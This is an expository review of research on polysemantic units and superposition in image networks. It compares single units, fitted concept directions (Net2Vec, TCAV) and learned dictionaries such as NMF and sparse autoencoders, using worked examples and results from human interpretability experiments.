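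To estimate how common such units are, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each unit's top 100 pictures to the part that drove its response and used CLIP to split them into two clusters. For a few hundred of the 2,048 units, or roughly 10 to 20 per cent, the pictures within each cluster were much more alike than the full set. But the researchers also inspected five randomly chosen units and judged three of them polysemantic. That would be somewhat surprising if only 10 to 20 per cent of the layer were polysemantic, although five units are too few for an estimate.

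### How the strongest pictures mislead

A unit's top pictures can hide the fact that it responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a unit's activation is about 10 for boars and about 7 for lipsticks. If the collection contains 60 boars, they will fill the top 60 places, and the unit will seem to respond only to boars. Likewise, the fc6 unit's top 15 pictures showed no bells or trucks, though it responds to both.

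Looking at more pictures can instead make a unit seem more mixed than it is. Nguyen and colleagues used a collection with 50 pictures per class, so any unit's top 1,000 must come from at least 20 classes, even if the unit is perfectly selective for one. The clusters for the "ostrich" output unit included leopards and lizards, although it was trained to respond only to ostriches. The fc6 unit may likewise respond much more weakly to bells and trucks than to turtles. Reporting the average activation for each cluster would help settle this.

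The words people choose to describe a unit can also make it seem more mixed than it is. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) describe unit 1506 from Dreyer and colleagues' work as responding to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Dreyer and colleagues' own description, white spots on either dark round objects or birds' wings, sounds almost like a single pattern. Similarly, a GoogLeNet unit in *Feature Visualization* responded to dogs and to a spoon, but the spoon had much the same colour and texture as dog fur.

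A unit can also seem to respond to unrelated things because the whole pictures that activate it contain things that have no effect on it. The pictures that activated one of Dreyer and colleagues' units included aeroplanes and boats, but the unit was responding to vegetation on the horizon.

### Three explanations

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A unit would then respond to lipsticks and boars because it contributes to the directions for both. The unit may instead respond to one visual feature that occurs in both kinds of picture but has no everyday name. Or it may respond to a broad category whose members look different, as one GoogLeNet unit seems to respond to many kinds of ball.

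The explanations predict different responses to new pictures. For the fc6 unit, they might be:

| Explanation | Should activate the unit | Should not activate the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition of separate features for turtles, divers, bells and so on | Other turtles, divers and bells | A plain drawing of round outlines |
| One visual feature, such as a round outline like goggles | Anything with that outline, including a plain drawing | Turtles and divers seen from angles that hide the outline |
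| A broad category, such as things found underwater | Coral and shipwrecks | Bells and wheels on land |

The unit's responses to bells, faces and trucks are evidence against the underwater category, at least as a full account of the unit. Nguyen and colleagues' heatmaps of the pixels that drove the response highlighted the outlines of divers and sharks, but also those of a bell, human heads and car wheels. This is consistent with the unit detecting round outlines, but the researchers found the heatmaps hard to interpret and concluded that they didn't know what the unit detects.

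Dreyer and colleagues' method gives another kind of evidence because it examines a unit's inputs. For each picture, they estimated how much every unit in the layer below contributed to the activation:

R_i = a_i × ∂a_k/∂a_i.

Here a_i is the activation of the lower unit, and ∂a_k/∂a_i is the rate at which the upper unit's activation, a_k, changes with a_i. If one visual feature explains the upper unit's response to both kinds of picture, roughly the same lower units should contribute to both responses, whereas different ones should contribute if the unit combines separate features.

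For unit 1929, the contributions for lipsticks and for boars formed separate clusters, which is evidence against a single shared feature. Unit 271 responded to toy windmills and dogs' ears, and the researchers concluded that it detects triangular shapes in both. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs in different clusters, so a measure based on CLIP would wrongly count this unit as polysemantic.

Separate inputs do not prove superposition, because a unit for balls might also need different inputs for golf balls and footballs. A broad category is unlikely to explain a unit that responds to lipsticks and boars, but only because it is hard to think of one that contains both and little else. The clusters also need checking, because the clustering method always returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for. In a few units, pictures from a single class, such as lacewings, were so alike that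 they distorted the grouping.

### Three features in two units

Black, Sharkey and colleagues explain how superposition could work in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), drawing on work by Elhage and colleagues from the same year. If a layer has at least as many units as features, each feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. If it has more features than units, some directions must overlap, so a response to one feature will interfere with the readings for others.

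The smallest useful example has two units and three features, A, B and C. The two units' values are coordinates on a plane, with A at an angle of 30 degrees, B at 150 and C at 270. A feature at angle θ adds cos θ to the first unit and sin θ to the second. The units' values can be negative, as in a real network before ReLU.

| Features in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Direction at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
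| A | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit gives 0.5 for both A and B, so its output doesn't distinguish them. If A stood for lipsticks and B for boars, this unit would look polysemantic. The first unit would look like a clean lipstick unit, because A is the only feature that, on its own, gives it a positive value.

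The last column is a weighted sum of the two units, 0.87 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2. The sum is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it separates A from the others even though unit 2 doesn't. If a unit in the next layer has these weights, ReLU removes the interference by turning the negative values into zero, so the unit outputs 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

This works badly when several features occur together. If A and B are both present, the reading for A falls to 0.5, and if all three are present, the values cancel out completely. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely appear in the same picture, which is almost certainly true of lipsticks and boars.

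In a less abstract example from Black and colleagues, one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If both are active, their combined input can activate a car unit in the next layer, while units for cats, clocks, dogs and dumbbells stay below their thresholds.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition, because features may not align with units even when the layer has room for all of them. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, A at 45 degrees from the first unit's axis and B at 135. The second unit responds at 0.71 to both, although each feature could have had its own unit. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that one can change the coordinates of a network without non-linear steps such as ReLU and leave its behaviour unchanged. There would be no reason to expect single units in such a network to match features.

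### Are units better than random combinations?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that single units are not special in real networks either. They looked for the pictures *x* that maximised

⟨φ(x), v⟩,

the sum of a layer's activations φ(x), each multiplied by a weight from the list *v*. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the top pictures for a single unit. For comparison, the researchers chose the weights at random.

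In a network that classified handwritten digits, the pictures that most activated one unit shared a straight diagonal stroke, and those that most activated one random combination of units shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the top pictures seemed to have something in common for both single units and random combinations. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information about meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual units. But they judged the similarities by eye, from small sets of top pictures, and did not count how often single units or random combinations had a clear theme.

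Bau and colleagues found that randomly mixing the units of conv5 removes 80 per cent of the unique detectors, which counts against the claim that units are no better than random combinations. If that claim were true, the mixed layer should have matched about as many labelled concepts as the original. Zhou and colleagues explain that the mixing was a random rotation, which replaces the 256 units of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random combinations at right angles to one another. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it restores the original values.

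Partial rotations removed fewer detectors than the full rotation. The researchers also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, but it dropped more in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

They then checked whether a network could still use a rotated layer by fixing the convolutional layers of a scene network and retraining only the fully connected layers above them. Accuracy rose from 50.3 to 51.9 per cent after retraining without a rotation, and to 51.7 per cent with one. This is expected because fc6 begins by computing weighted sums and can learn weights that undo the rotation, but it confirms that a layer can support equally accurate classification with far fewer units that match concepts.

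One of Zhou and colleagues' examples helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and random combinations of units. The top pictures for a random combination that matched heads looked highly consistent, but across the whole collection it overlapped less with labelled heads than the original unit did. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units. Inspecting a handful of top pictures is therefore too lenient a test to show how much better the single units are.

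The rotation test shows that single units in this layer match labelled concepts much more often than random combinations of units do, but it doesn't show that they match better than every other combination. A random combination gives almost every unit some weight, typically about 1/16 in a layer of 256. If only one unit responds to lamps, the other 255 can easily outweigh its response. A chosen combination of a few units might match lamps better than any single unit, and methods such as sparse autoencoders are designed to find such combinations.

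The test also doesn't show that the units respond to only one thing, since Network Dissection ignores all but each unit's best label.

ReLU may explain why features line up with units as often as they do. It acts on each unit separately, so rotating a layer's activations before ReLU changes the result. Black and colleagues describe the hypothesis that operations like this encourage independent features to align with single units.

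This alignment also depends on the training method. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training. It had far fewer detectors than the version without batch normalisation, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 per cent instead of 50.0). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for features to rotate out of alignment with individual units during training.

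### Measuring how mixed a unit is

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, developed a score to replace judgements by eye. They applied it to the last two groups of layers in a ResNet-50, called layer3 and layer4. For each unit, they found the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly, encoded them with CLIP, and sorted them into between two and five clusters. They then calculated three scores and compared each with what they would expect by chance:

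| Score | What it measures | How they estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| S | How well separated the clusters are | Random rotations of the CLIP encodings |
| Q | How closely the clusters match the pictures' class labels | Random shuffling of the cluster assignments |
| D | How much better a cluster's best text description fits than its second best | Unrelated or shuffled descriptions |

To calibrate a score, they subtracted the mean of 20 chance scores and divided by their standard deviation, which gives a value *z*. They then converted this to 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so that 0.5 means no better than chance and values near 1 mean far better. The polysemanticity index is the product of the three calibrated scores:

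PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂.

A unit whose three scores are all at chance has an index of 0.125. The index is 0.68 if all three scores are two standard deviations above chance, and 0.39 if two are that high and the third is at chance.

The median unit in layer4 had a higher index than three-quarters of the units in layer3. One high-scoring unit in layer4 responded to both column-like structures and foliage. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar impression from their synthesised images, in which units in later layers had more varied facets, but they chose those examples by hand.

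The chance level for the index S can't work as described, because rotating all the encodings together leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the rotated clusters should score the same as the originals. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that S separates real from randomised units perfectly in layer4, so their calculation presumably differed from their description.

The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches per unit instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated at only about 0.42 with the original. Replacing the CLIP text encoder changed D even more, and the old and new scores correlated at 0.21.

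Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring units by replacing the patch that activated each unit most strongly. A new patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters correspond to features that cause the unit to activate. But if a unit responds to two kinds of patch, either kind should activate it. The drop could mean that one cluster activates the unit less than the other, or that the response also depends on the rest of the image.

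The difference between the two layers may reflect what their units respond to rather than how mixed the units are. Gupta and Kumar found that high-scoring units in layer3 tended to respond to textures and simple patterns, such as fur or stripes, while those in layer4 responded to things like dog faces and car wheels. Images of the latter are easier to describe in words and more closely tied to particular classes, so they can raise D and Q without the unit being any more mixed. The index also doesn't check whether the clusters are unrelated. A unit with separate clusters of dog faces and dog legs could score as highly as one that responds to lipsticks and boars.

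## Do directions and learned dictionaries do better than single units?

A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units. Random directions match far fewer labelled concepts than single units do, but researchers can also choose the weights deliberately. Some choose weights to fit a concept that people have already labelled. Others find patterns that recur in a layer's activations and name them afterward.

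### Fitting a direction to a labelled concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, fitted a direction to each of the 682 concepts that have outlines in Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection. They mainly used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. As in Network Dissection, unit *k* counts as active wherever its activation A_k exceeds its threshold T_k. For each concept, they learned one weight w_k per unit and predicted the concept's outline in picture *x* with

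M(x) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k]).

The term 1[…] is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if the result is above 0.5. Suppose the weights for "bus" were 2 for a wheel unit, 1 for a window unit and −4 for a face unit. The result would be 0.95 where only the wheel and window units were active, but 0.27 where all three were.

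A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. The researchers picked the best single unit for each concept on one set of pictures and compared it with the combination on another. In a second test, they used the average of each activation map to decide whether the concept appeared anywhere in a picture. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit:

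| Layer | Outlining the concept | Deciding whether the picture contains it |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training pictures or very small objects. Of the 133 conv5 failures in the second test, 103 involved concepts that appeared in at most 20 training pictures. The single unit probably did better in these cases because 20 pictures are too few to fit 256 weights, not because it represented the concept completely.

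The combination outlines concepts better partly because a unit that is active at 0.5 per cent of positions can cover only a little of a large concept, whereas several units can cover different parts of it. This may be why colours, which fill large areas, needed 128 units for the best performance, while objects needed 16 and parts and materials only eight. (*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used the 16-unit version as a baseline.) Combinations also did better for most concepts in the second test, which avoids this problem because it doesn't use thresholds.

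The outlining test is also lenient because it uses only pictures that contain the concept. A "bus" direction could outline every lorry in pictures without buses without lowering its score.

From conv3 onwards, for about 80 per cent of concepts, the units that outlined a concept best on their own also tended to get larger weights in these combinations. A unit's name from Network Dissection is therefore often a fair guess at one concept it contributes to. But in many pictures, the area outlined by the best single unit for "dog" did not overlap the dog, and some units were useful for several concepts. Unit 66 in conv5, for example, seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

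Combining units improved the outlines two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones. Zhou and colleagues found few object units in self-supervised networks, but Fong and Vedaldi's result suggests that these networks do contain information about objects, spread over more units.

### Testing whether a class score depends on a direction

A direction can locate a concept without affecting the network's answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to test for this effect. The user defines a concept with example pictures, such as photographs of striped things, and collects random pictures for comparison. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction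 perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

The next step is to calculate whether a small move along *v* would raise the score of a class, such as "zebra". If f(x) stands for the layer's activations for picture *x*, and h for the zebra score as a function of those activations, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where ∇h lists the rate at which the score rises with each activation. In a layer with two units, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the rates for one picture are 0.5 and −0.1, then S is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:

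TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures).

If moving the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. The size of each effect doesn't change the TCAV score, so a sensitivity of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.22.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. This removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. With 500 repetitions, however, even an average close to 0.5 can be statistically significant, so passing the test doesn't mean the concept matters much.

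To check TCAV, the researchers also trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate how much each relied on the rest of the picture. TCAV's results closely matched these estimates. When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a network's answer, they were right 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

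TCAV doesn't require any single unit to represent stripes. If *v* has a weight of 1 for one unit and 0 for the rest, S is the rate at which the class score rises with that unit's activation. S can be high even when the unit is inactive in the picture, whereas ablating an inactive unit changes nothing. TCAV and ablation can therefore give different results for the same unit and both be correct.

A concept's direction may be poorly determined. Kim and colleagues gave a separate weight to every position in every activation map, which would mean 43,264 weights in a layer the size of AlexNet's conv5. For some concepts they used only 30 example pictures. With so many more weights than pictures, many different directions can separate the examples perfectly.

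### Learning a dictionary

Dictionary methods start without labelled concepts. They record a layer's activations for many pictures and look for a set of directions, called a dictionary, that can rebuild each picture's activations as a sum of a few of those directions.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) arranges the activations in a table A, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. It then finds two tables without negative entries, Z and D, that minimise

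‖A − ZDᵀ‖,

the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Each column of D is a direction, with one weight per unit. Each row of Z is a picture's code, which gives the amount of each direction in that picture.

For example, a layer with three units might have two directions, (2, 1, 0) for lipsticks and (0, 1, 2) for boars. A picture with a code of 3 for lipsticks and 1 for boars then has activations of (6, 4, 2). The code has a separate value for each concept, but the second unit's activation of 4 is the sum of 3 from lipsticks and 1 from boars, so the unit looks polysemantic on its own.

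A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a small network that calculates the code. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write its two steps as

z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc) and ê = W_dec z + b_pre.

The first step encodes the activations *e* as a code *z*, and the second rebuilds them as *ê*. Here σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, the *b* terms are constants, and the columns of W_dec are the learned directions, usually called features. In the original version, training minimises

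‖e − ê‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises codes with many or large values. Without the second term, an SAE with at least as many features as the layer has units could copy the units. The second term discourages copying. For example, if two units are often active together at 3 and 4, copying them gives a penalty of 7λ, while a single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds both with a penalty of 5λ.

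Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) explain in *Beyond the Hard Budget* that the penalty also shrinks activations and leaves some features permanently inactive. A common alternative, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values in each code. Their Top-k SAEs have 8,192 features, of which 32, 64 or 128 can be active for one picture.

Later layers receive a unit's activation directly, but the network never calculates a dictionary feature's activation as a separate number. Researchers also choose how many features to learn, how sparse to make them and which images to use, so one layer can yield many different dictionaries.

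### Can people predict what activates them?

The main human evidence on single units comes from an experiment in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that barely activated it, then chose which of two new pictures also activated it strongly. The experiment covered 80 units in each of nine networks, and more capable networks weren't necessarily more interpretable. People chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

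In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used these results to test an automatic substitute for the participants. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between the five pictures that most activate a unit or direction, as measured by another image network. This kind of similarity predicted people's choices moderately well in ResNet-50's early layers (AUC up to 0.71) but less well in later ones, so they applied the index to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

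The researchers clustered the layer's activations with K-means and used the clusters to define directions. These directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units, NMF directions and the best sparse autoencoder, which had a mean of −0.0188 against −0.0159 for K-means, in arbitrary units. But K-means groups pictures with similar activations, so one would expect the top pictures for each direction to look alike. The improvement over single units was largest when similarity was measured by colour and smaller when it was measured by category labels. The result is therefore good evidence about simple visual patterns but little evidence about objects.

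Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used human participants to compare units with dictionary directions. They selected 80 units from many layers of ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and used NMF to find ten directions in that layer's activations. They kept the direction that was strongest in the largest number of those pictures.

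Each participant was tested on only units or only directions. In each trial, they saw nine pictures that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine others as a contrast, then picked which of two new pictures matched the first group.

In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed by elimination. If the contrast pictures and one of the new pictures showed monkeys, people could pick the other new picture without working out what the reference pictures had in common. In the other two experiments, the researchers chose contrast pictures with the same ImageNet labels as the reference pictures, or closely related ones.

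| Experiment | Correct for units | Correct for directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary contrast pictures | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrast pictures with matched labels | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, contrast pictures with matched labels | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The advantage in ResNet-50 grew when the labels matched, so elimination is unlikely to explain it. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 76.2 per cent means they knew the answer in 52 per cent of trials, and a score of 85.1 per cent means they knew it in 70 per cent. Directions are clearly easier to recognise, but people could also recognise the pattern for many single units.

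People did better on directions from deeper layers than from earlier ones, while depth made no significant difference for units. The class scores were also at least as sensitive to the directions as to the units, which suggests that the directions mattered at least as much to the network's answers.

The choice between units and directions also changed which network seemed more interpretable. People did about equally well on units from the two networks, but better on ResNet-50's directions than on VGG-16's. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50. They measured how close each direction *d* is to a single unit with

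H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where *p* is the number of units in the layer, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 if one unit has all the weight and 0 if all units have equal weight. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 units, these values would correspond to equal weights on about 100 and 86 units, so the typical direction in either network is far from a single unit.

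The experiment favours directions in one respect. The researchers used NMF to look for patterns only within the pictures that activated a particular unit, then chose the most common pattern. Finding a clearer pattern among the pictures that activate a unit most strongly is easier than dividing a whole layer's activations into clear patterns. The researchers leave dictionaries learned from whole layers to future work.

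Colin and colleagues later found that elimination inflates scores in the original test by different amounts for different networks. They repeated the test with reference pictures from the middle of each unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50's units are 23 points above this baseline and ViT-B/32's are about 26 points above theirs, which reverses the order of the two networks.

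### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

To avoid the problem, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two other tasks. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated an SAE feature, heatmaps of where it was active and a synthesised image. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers, two trained with labels (ViT-S and ViT-B), two on pictures alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) and two on pictures with text (CLIP and SigLIP).

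| Network | Location score (50 is chance) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |

People could locate features in all six networks much better than chance, and they did best with ViT-B. Networks that were better at classifying or segmenting pictures did not tend to have more interpretable features. The comparison may favour the label-trained networks, because the researchers trained the SAEs on ImageNet pictures and selected the features that mattered most for ImageNet classes. They also didn't test single units, so we can't tell from the scores how much the SAEs helped.

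People's confidence was a poor guide, since they were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest scores for both location and agreement. Evidently, a set of pictures can seem to have an obvious theme that isn't what activates the feature, as with the top pictures for single units.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested descriptions of features by using them to predict activations. They divided pictures into a four-by-four grid and had one model caption each square. For five pictures that strongly activated a feature, they gave a language model the caption and activation for each square and had it describe what the feature responds to. The language model then used this description to predict the activations for five more such pictures and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

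They trained three kinds of SAE on the activations of three networks for three collections of pictures, which makes 27 combinations. The last column below averages the nine scores for each kind:

| Kind of SAE | Share of features active at once | Share of variation rebuilt | Mean prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a penalty | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| Top-k | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
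| Matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

All three kinds rebuilt the activations well, but the descriptions predicted them only weakly. Shuffling the captions reduced a score of 0.35 to about zero, so the descriptions do contain information about the features. Some of the weakness may come from the captions, which lose visual detail. The first two kinds were also hardly sparse, with a fifth to a half of their features active at once, so these SAEs are a poor test of whether sparsity makes features interpretable.

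Other common measures disagree, so they don't settle the question. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between their score and the Monosemanticity Score, which uses an image network to measure how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to each other. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the Monosemanticity Score depends heavily on which network is used. CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, partly because even unrelated pictures get fairly high similarity values with CLIP. The average similarity between pictures was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3. They also show SAE features that still look polysemantic, including one for islands and musical instruments, and another for animals, textures, boats and food.

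### One layer, many dictionaries

A layer's units are fixed, but its SAE features depend on how the SAE is trained. For a vision transformer trained on labels, Jacquier and colleagues report a mean Monosemanticity Score of 0.35 when 32 features could be active at once and 0.16 when 128 could. Penalizing feature activations outside the 32 largest for each picture raised the score from 0.35 to 0.47 without making the SAE worse at reconstructing the network's activations. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same activations equally well but differ in how coherent their features seem.

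The number of features is another arbitrary choice. A larger dictionary may split one feature for dogs into several for different breeds, and neither version is obviously correct. Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index was about the same with 128, 256 and 512 directions, so it provides no basis for choosing among those sizes.

The features a dictionary learns can also vary between training runs. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found SAE features unstable or fragile, and Colin and colleagues chose NMF partly because it is more stable. If a "bus" feature appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to argue that the network itself has it.

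### Categories and context again

People in these experiments saw mostly ordinary photographs. A feature that responds to streets can be as easy to predict as one that responds to buses, so a high score doesn't mean a feature represents an object.

Some features follow the trained categories fairly closely. For each feature, Jacquier and colleagues calculated what share of the pictures that activated it belonged to the most common ImageNet class among them. With 32 features active per picture, the average share was between 22 and 29 per cent for three networks. If 32 of 8,192 features are active for each picture, the average feature is active for about 195 of the 50,000 test pictures. In a random set of that size drawn from 1,000 classes, the most common class would have only about three pictures, or less than 2 per cent.

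The share is also limited because each class has only 50 test pictures. A feature that is active for 195 pictures can't score above 26 per cent, even if it responds to every picture in a class. A feature for four breeds of dog would score 25 per cent, and so would one for a single breed and 150 unrelated pictures. Such features may follow groups broader than the classes, like the bird and mammal units in GoogLeNet, but this measure can't distinguish them from features that respond to unrelated pictures.

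Context can enter a direction through the labels. Fong and Vedaldi fitted two directions for "wheel" in the same layer, one to outlines of wheels and the other to labels that gave only whether a picture contained a wheel. The concepts with the most similar directions were "bicycle" and "motorbike" for the first, and included "headlight", "car" and "road" for the second. Only the second direction had to rely on whatever distinguishes whole pictures with wheels from those without. In TCAV, context can enter through the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example photographs showed people in suits.

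SAEs learn without labels, but their features can also mix objects with context. Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to locate and describe in networks whose features were active in small areas. The correlation between small active areas and the location score was 0.91, though this was based on only six networks. They suggest that more diffuse features combine local content with the wider scene.

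Context may even raise a feature's score on the coherence measure that Filus and Pokuciński propose. A feature scores high if the pictures that activate it also activate many of the same other features. Their example is a feature for birds' wings, which would often be active together with features for beaks and feathers. By the same reasoning, a bus feature would score well if buses always appeared with roads, and a feature for roads could score just as well.

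Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied image networks connected to language models and found background features that looked like animal features. To describe an SAE feature, they gave the network a blank white picture, added the feature's direction to the activations at every position, and asked the language model what the picture showed. Random directions of the same length produced much worse descriptions.

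They compared these descriptions with ones based on the five pictures that activated each feature most, and examined the 300 features where the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active region. One feature seemed to respond to dense, thin branches, but the description based on its top pictures was of a bird perched on a branch. In one of the two networks, 125 of the 300 descriptions changed from a background to an animal like this when the language model saw whole pictures with heatmaps. Only 19 did when the researchers hid everything outside the active region. The researchers chose features on which the two methods disagreed most, so these errors must be rarer across the whole dictionary.
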